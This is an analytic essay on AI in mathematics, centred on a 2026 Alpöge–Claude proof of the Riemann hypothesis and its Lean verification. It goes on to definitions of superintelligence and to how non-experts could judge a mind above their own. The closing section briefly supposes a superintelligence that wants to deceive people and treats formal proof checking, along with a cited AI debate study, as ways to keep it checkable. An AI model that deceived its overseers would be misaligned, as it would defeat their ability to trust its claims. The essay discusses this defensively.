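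Stepanov had found a way to get errors of square-root size in a simpler setting, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system with *q* elements. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, so its degree limits the number of solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,000, for example, has at most 1,000 roots. Some roots count more than once. The polynomial (*x* − 1)³ has degree 3, but its only root is 1, which has multiplicity 3. If every root of a polynomial of degree 1,000 has multiplicity 10, it has at most 100 distinct roots.

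Higher multiplicity therefore gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions, but it also requires a polynomial of higher degree. In simplified form, the limit for multiplicity *M* is *q* + *q*/*M* + *M*. For *q* = 10,000, this gives:

| Multiplicity | Limit on the number of solutions | Excess over *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,010 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 11,010 | 1,010 |

The best choice is 100, which is √*q*, and the excess is then 2√*q*.

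Mathematicians recognize multiplicity by differentiating. For example, (*x* − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at *x* = 1. But whole numbers such as 12 have no useful derivative, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to the ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts as a substitute for differentiation. These turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Each lift imitates an extra unit of multiplicity, so they considered applying several in a row.

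Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*, which is a thousand lifts for primes up to a million and a million for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge found this astonishing but added, "what else could it be?", probably because √*q* is the best multiplicity in Stepanov's setting too.

Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, although Alpöge writes that the simplified problem "led us" to the chain. Either way, once they had decided to imitate Stepanov, √*X* was the natural guess. The surprising part is that such an enormous chain could work, and Claude seems to have done most of the technical work to make it succeed. This was more than calculation, but Claude did not think of the whole strategy by itself.

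### What the computer checks establish

The groups that certified the proof within a day vouched for both its formal statement and its steps. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports favourable answers to all four for this proof.

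1. Is the statement the right one? Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, so he could not have quietly proved something easier.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. Does it prove exactly that statement? A separate tool confirmed that it does.
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Every proof checker accepted it, and nobody found any sign of such a fault.

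The first question matters because a computer will certify a useless theorem. If someone defined the zeta function so that it had no zeros, the claim that all its zeros lie on a line would be trivially true.

The checkers are small programs that, unlike a language model, apply fixed logical rules. A bug in one of them could let a false proof through, so the groups used several, written in different programming languages. Mint (2026) reports that two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

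A physics student attracted wide attention by claiming that the code does not prove the hypothesis. Singal (2026) finds in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that experts disagree with her and that the checks have held up. A serious critic would now have to show a mistake in the one-line statement or a fault that all the checkers share.

### What mathematicians understood by December

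The first version of the proof was 17 million lines long, much longer than it needed to be. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. They also published a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both passed independent checks.

Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 that is divisible by 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) must be zero. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, which eventually limits the error in the count of primes.

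Rubinstein's longer guide, written with help from three AI systems, is still incomplete. By 22 November it was 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but she did not derive the key arithmetic bound it needs. Two other versions are more than a thousand pages each. AI systems did much of the writing, and no person has independently reviewed either in full.

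Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem is true and roughly how the argument goes, but nobody yet understands all of it or knows how much of it is new. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, so the proof could be a brilliant combination of known tools, or it could contain an idea that changes number theory. Once people have written it out in ordinary mathematics, they can compare each part with earlier work.

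Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited until then. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal describes what Alpöge released as "garbled" in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### Masullo's unfinished draft

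Conrad also had a personal reason to care about the timing, because his former student Masullo had begun a rival proof in the first year of his doctorate. Masullo was aiming at a broader family of functions than Alpöge was, and he and Conrad expected to spend another year on the text. Conrad told The Washington Post that if they said nothing, people would come to believe that human creativity needs AI.

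They therefore let Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, publish the draft within hours of Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people, with the help of AI models, had found and reported problems in the proof. He took no position on whether the strategy is correct.

Conrad has said that the draft has no major gaps, but that is hard to reconcile with its contents. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 has a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Masullo's approach may still be right, but the draft is not yet evidence that a person working without AI has proved the hypothesis.

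### Tao on failures and forecasts

Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős's problems, and warns there that people report successes far more often than failures. If AI systems tried 700 open problems and solved 2 percent, newspapers would have 14 discoveries to write about, and readers might conclude that AI can solve most problems. We know about Claude's summer failure mainly because it led to a useful result. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions another failure, by an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

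Naming the target in advance reduces this bias. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. For decades, though, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. He is right that nobody can accuse Anthropic of choosing an obscure target afterwards. But we can't tell from one success how often Claude would solve other equally hard problems.

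Tao did not expect this success. In October, 35 days before the announcement, he said the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050 as a possible date. He had explained in March that mathematicians value the problem because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

Other forecasters were wrong too. According to Understanding AI, forecasters with good track records had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. When someone asked Claude about a proof within 40 days, it gave a 0.05 percent chance.

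Tao was clearly wrong about the date, since his estimate covered people and AI working together. It is less clear whether he was wrong about current AI, because Claude was working from Alpöge's ideas and may have been a better model than any Tao had been able to try. Still, a leading expert who thought a solution was decades away can't have regarded the achievement as routine.

### The Einstein test

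Open problems are useful tests of originality because a model can't have memorized a solution that doesn't exist yet. But the people who work with the model may supply the crucial ideas. Hassabis's Einstein test would remove their help. In one version, he would train a model only on texts up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

His choice of date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The training data for a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already include the leap that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. The model would still have to find the right geometry and equations, which took Einstein four more years and Grossmann's help. A test of the leap itself would need training data that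 ends before Einstein's 1907 paper.

Michael Hla tried a small version of this experiment. He trained a language model from scratch on texts from before 1900 and then described to it some of the experiments that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. He reported that its output sometimes described light as coming in definite quantities of energy, and even suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. But he considered the model too small to reason properly.

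These answers are weak evidence of discovery. Physicists in 1900 had hundreds of puzzling results, and Hla had already picked out the ones that turned out to matter. He also knew the right answer, so he could recognize a promising sentence among many poor ones. A model that had discovered general relativity should be able to write down the theory's equations and calculate the drift in Mercury's orbit.

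Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger historical model, called talkie, from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. That text is too recent for a test of relativity, but researchers can test the model on later inventions such as computer programming. After seeing a few examples, talkie wrote some very simple programs in Python, a language released in 1991. In one case, it was given a program that encodes messages and changed a plus sign to a minus to make one that decodes them.

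The makers of talkie also found that the model contained information about some events after 1930. Modern text can get into a collection of old text through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a recent introduction to an old book. At 500 tokens a page, 260 billion tokens is 520 million pages. If one page in 100,000 were modern, the model would have been trained on 5,200 modern pages, and a few of them could reveal relativity.

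Stricter filtering removes more of these pages but also leaves less text to train on. Even talkie's collection is small by current standards, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. A failure in the Einstein test might therefore show only that people had not written enough by 1911 to train a good language model.

Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues avoided both problems in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by generating their own data. They simulated planets in millions of solar systems and trained a model to predict where each planet would go next. They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*², where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance between them.

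The model predicted the orbits very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces and looked for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a complicated one that made no physical sense. They also got different formulas for different samples of solar systems, even though Newton's law is the same everywhere. The model had learned to predict orbits without finding the simple law behind them, much as astronomers could predict eclipses long before Newton.

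This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a discovery. We can infer less from it about a system like Claude, because the model was tiny, had seen only planetary positions and could not reason in words or propose a law and test it. The researchers gave a similar task to some 2025 language models, which also failed to recover the law from the numbers, even though they had certainly read about Newton.

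## What superintelligence adds to expertise

An expert only has to be reliably better than most people in a narrow field. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at almost everything. Some writers add that it would think much faster than people or exist in millions of copies. A machine whose only advantages were speed and the number of copies might match a vast number of experts without being a genius.

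### Definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design a better one, which would design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

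The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for a few exceptions, much as aeroplanes fly faster and higher than any bird but can't land on a twig. The definition does not specify who decides which domains are of interest. If comforting the dying is one of them, a machine that outperforms every scientist but comforts people poorly could still fail to meet the definition.

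*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale ranks systems by how many people they outperform and separates narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
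| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The examples date from September 2023. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with fluent, literate people. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" means less here than it usually does, since a spelling and grammar checker qualifies.

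Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists the properties behind his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can do whatever a person can do while working remotely on a computer, and do it more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
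- It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei does not require the system to be *far* smarter than a Nobel laureate, so his margin over the best people is smaller than Good's or Bostrom's. He compensates with speed and numbers. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking each year as ten million people, more than the world's roughly nine million full-time researchers. He supported this speed by noting in 2024 that models could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he thought such systems could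 arrive within one to two years.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". That is a much higher standard than surpassing every individual, because people working together can do things that none could do alone, such as build a passenger jet.

### Where human percentiles run out

The Levels of AGI scale has no level for genius. Galton's eminent men, at one in 4,000, were at the 99.975th percentile of the population. Level 4 starts lower, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. In a field with 50,000 skilled people, 500 meet that threshold, and most of them are excellent professionals whom nobody calls geniuses. Level 4 therefore includes both these professionals and geniuses, while a system at level 5 outperforms every human genius.

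Researchers would also find it hard to measure these differences. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. But a random sample of 1,000 people has a 78 percent chance of including nobody as rare as Galton's eminent men, so a system that beat the whole sample might be much less able than Einstein or far more able.

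Burnell and colleagues say a system in the 99th percentile on everything would still need further scrutiny. They considered requiring it to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to work out. They also don't treat creativity as a separate faculty, because judgements of quality are so subjective.

Breadth is just as hard to define. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the Levels of AGI scale for dividing systems into only narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Adding degrees doesn't settle which tasks should count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the company claiming success often chooses the set.

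### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. One of these, speed superintelligence, can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do the thinking for a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance is far beyond anything that exists today. It works best on tasks that can be divided into parts. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years. A Wiles who thought 100 times as fast might have finished in under a month, but 100 copies of him would probably have taken much longer than that, because later steps depended on earlier ones.

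Groups can also waste the talent they have. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Strong young players advised them, and they gave Kasparov a hard game, but he won. A vote favours moves that many people can see are good, so it may miss the best move if only a genius sees it.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom compares the difference to the one between people and other animals. A million chimpanzees with a million years would not prove that there are infinitely many primes. Quality superintelligence is the form closest to Schopenhauer's genius, who hits a target that others can't see.

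A person with enough pencils and paper could in principle carry out every step of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one, so one might doubt that quality is separate from speed. In practice, no one could finish. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At ten seconds per operation, a person would need more than 60,000 years to produce one token, and would not know what it meant. Bostrom accepts a different connection, that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

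### Whether a million experts equal one genius

Suppose a problem requires one key idea, and each expert who tries has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of it. If a million experts try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With ten million, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A genius with a one-in-ten chance of having the idea is as likely to find it as about 105,000 of these experts trying independently. That fits Merton's definition of a scientific genius as someone who does alone what would otherwise take many others.

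The calculation assumes that each attempt has some chance of success. If the experts lack a concept that the idea requires, extra copies add nothing. It would be hard to tell this from the results, since a million attempts would probably all fail even if each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

It also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may all have the same blind spots.

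| How the copies think | Average chance per attempt | Chance that a million attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in a million | 63% |
| In groups of 100 that always have the same ideas | 1 in a million | 1% |
| There is a 10% chance that their training makes the idea possible, and each copy then has a 1 in 100,000 chance | 1 in a million | 10% |
| The idea is out of reach for all of them | 0 | 0% |

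In the 10 percent case, running ten million copies instead of one million would make almost no difference. Training a second model differently would help more. If that model also had a 10 percent chance, independent of the first, the overall chance would rise to 19 percent. Amodei suggests that developers could fine-tune groups of copies for particular tasks, which might make them think less alike.

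Many discoveries need more than one idea. Suppose a solution takes two, and each expert has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of each. If a million experts never talk to one another, the chance that any of them will think of both is only about one in a million. But if somebody recognizes the first idea as progress and tells everyone, all million can look for the second. The chance that at least one of them finds a given idea is about 63 percent, so the chance of getting both is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 percent. Copies of an AI system therefore help much more on problems where they can recognize partial success.

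Copies of an AI system also have to share what they know. A million copies form about 500 billion pairs, too many for every copy to communicate directly with every other. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected linked machines to organize themselves in a hierarchy. He thought that if they communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organize, as a company or country can when it grows too large.

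History gives some reason to doubt that having more experts is enough to produce more geniuses. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* guesses that the world now has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many composers as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with better training, but not 1,000 Mozarts. He attributes this to limited attention, since a field can read and recognize only so much work. Another commenter replies that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries, and that general relativity could be invented only once.

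If attention is scarce, copies of an AI system could supply it by reading one another's work, but they would still face harder problems than Newton did if the easy discoveries have already been made. Both explanations could be true, and the commenters offer little evidence to decide between them.

### The distance from an ordinary person to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues on evolutionary grounds that people overestimate how far above them a genius is. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he writes that they treat the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, although the two are almost indistinguishable on the scale of all possible minds.

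1. A complex organ, such as the brain, needs many genes that work together.
2. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes. If an organ needed 20 genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a million would have them all.
3. Natural selection can therefore build complex organs only from genes that nearly everyone has.
4. All healthy people therefore have brains of the same basic design, and Einstein's differed only in details.
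5. Engineers can build minds with other designs, so the range of possible minds is much wider than the human range. An AI system that reaches the level of an ordinary person may soon pass Einstein.

Good had made a similar argument about cost. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times as much, but engineers could have "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. He guessed that this would happen by 1978.

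The argument about genes is plausible, but it shows only that Einstein's brain had a similar design to other people's. A small difference in design could still greatly affect what someone achieves, as small differences in ability do in Shockley's model.

AI systems have crossed the human range at very different speeds, and Yudkowsky's claim fits mathematics far better than chess. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack could compete with amateurs, but no program beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Progress was much faster in mathematics, where Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as at most somewhat better than unskilled people, and by 2026 AI systems were helping to settle famous conjectures.

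A more basic objection is that minds may not lie on one scale, as Schwitzgebel and Chilson argue. Yudkowsky makes a claim about distance, but even if a machine beat Einstein at every task, we would not know from that whether the gap between them was larger than the gap between Einstein and his neighbour. Forecasts of exponential growth have the same problem because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out, a curve of rising intelligence needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

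Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a quantity in 2007, without using people as the yardstick. They score an agent π by how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

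The formula gives a single number for a person, a chess program or a machine unlike either. Researchers can only approximate this number because no general method can calculate K, the length of the shortest program. K also depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter's definition still involves an arbitrary choice of weights, even though it doesn't refer to people. Using a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher.

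### Savant systems and superintelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the idea that AI will advance from narrow skill to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, she classes both superintelligence and "savant systems" as forms of hyperintelligence. A savant system is superhuman in at least one ability but below the ordinary human level in others, while a superintelligence has no significant intellectual deficits compared with people.

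Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems. They are much more general than a chess program, but they have sometimes failed at tasks as simple as counting. She reserves the term "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things to meet that standard, so they may never build a strict AGI on the way to superintelligence. People who wait for AI to seem human before they worry about superintelligence could therefore get no warning.

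Her distinction also separates genius from superintelligence. If genius is a matter of achievement, a savant system could be a genius without being a superintelligence. Someone who thinks genius is general mental power would disagree.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savant-like systems are much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. But developers can look for a system's weaknesses and train it to reduce them, so the uneven abilities of today's systems are only moderate evidence about later ones.

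### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei thinks the benefit of extra intelligence can be limited by shortages of other inputs, so he does not expect a country of geniuses to solve every problem at once. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the benefit from adding a little more of one input. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from more pilots.

Experiments are one limit on how much faster thinking can speed up research. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of experiments and trials that nobody can shorten. A system that thinks 100 times as fast reduces the four years to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over six years.

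Data can be scarce too. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a million times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

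Institutions impose further limits. Regulators require clinical trials, people are slow to change their habits, and a well-behaved AI system would not break the law to save time. Amodei thinks AI systems will gradually find ways around many of these obstacles, for example by designing better trials, but not around the laws of physics.

He still expects major discoveries in biology to come at least ten times as often with AI. A small number of researchers make most of them, often several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also thinks most discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. This answers the objection about slow experiments, since ten six-year projects can produce ten times as many results as one. But ten projects also need more laboratories, animals and technicians.

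His evidence that biologists miss discoveries for lack of intelligence is weaker because, like Wolf, he overstates how long it took anyone to use CRISPR to edit genes. Mathematics has hardly any of these obstacles, so we can infer little from its 2026 results about how quickly AI could cure a disease.

### How people could recognize a mind above their own

A superintelligence would be better than every human expert, so even the experts would be novices beside it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of evidence:

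1. the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who assess experts think of them, as shown by degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their records of past success

Arguments are risky evidence because a novice may mistake fluency for knowledge, but they can still help. In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. When two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, people chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had no help. But these people could have understood the story if they had read it, whereas someone might not be able to follow a superintelligence however much they read.

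Agreement between experts adds evidence only if they think independently. If two independent experts are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and we have no other reason to favour either answer, they are right about 94 percent of the time when they agree. If one copies the other, the figure stays at 80 percent. The same answer from a million copies of one model might therefore be little better evidence than the answer from one copy.

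People write the benchmarks, so a perfect score shows only that a system can answer what they thought to ask. Companies that sell AI profit if customers believe it is superintelligent. In 1962, Good joked that political advice from machines would work wonders if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

Track records are the most promising evidence. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Similarly, a beginner who cannot explain a single move by the best chess programs can still see that they beat grandmasters.

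Even in chess, games against people are a poor way to measure how far above them a program is. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2,800 would score about 5 percent against a program rated 3,300 and 1 percent against one rated 3,600, so it would take many games to tell the programs apart. If the programs played each other, the stronger would score about 85 percent, and the difference would show up quickly. People can trust that result because they know the rules and can check who won.

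People can check a predicted eclipse without understanding the astronomy, but they have to wait for it to happen. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof without that wait. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem they mean, they can trust the theorem without trusting or understanding whoever proved it, whether that was a student, a genius or a superintelligence that wanted to deceive them.

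This works only for claims that someone can state formally. A proof that a drug will work in a mathematical model of a cell does not show that the model is right, so doctors still need a trial. Advice on how to prevent a war is even harder to test, because nobody can run the same crisis twice. A good record in mathematics would be some reason to listen to such advice, but not enough reason to rely on it, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an auditor who judges accounts well but misses fraud.

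A proof checker cannot compare the importance of two theorems. Suppose a machine with a flawless record ranked an obscure statement about whole numbers above the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians could wait to see whether the statement led to results they already cared about. If it led only to theorems that the machine alone considered important, they would have no independent way to tell whether the ranking reflected a deep insight or a strange preference.
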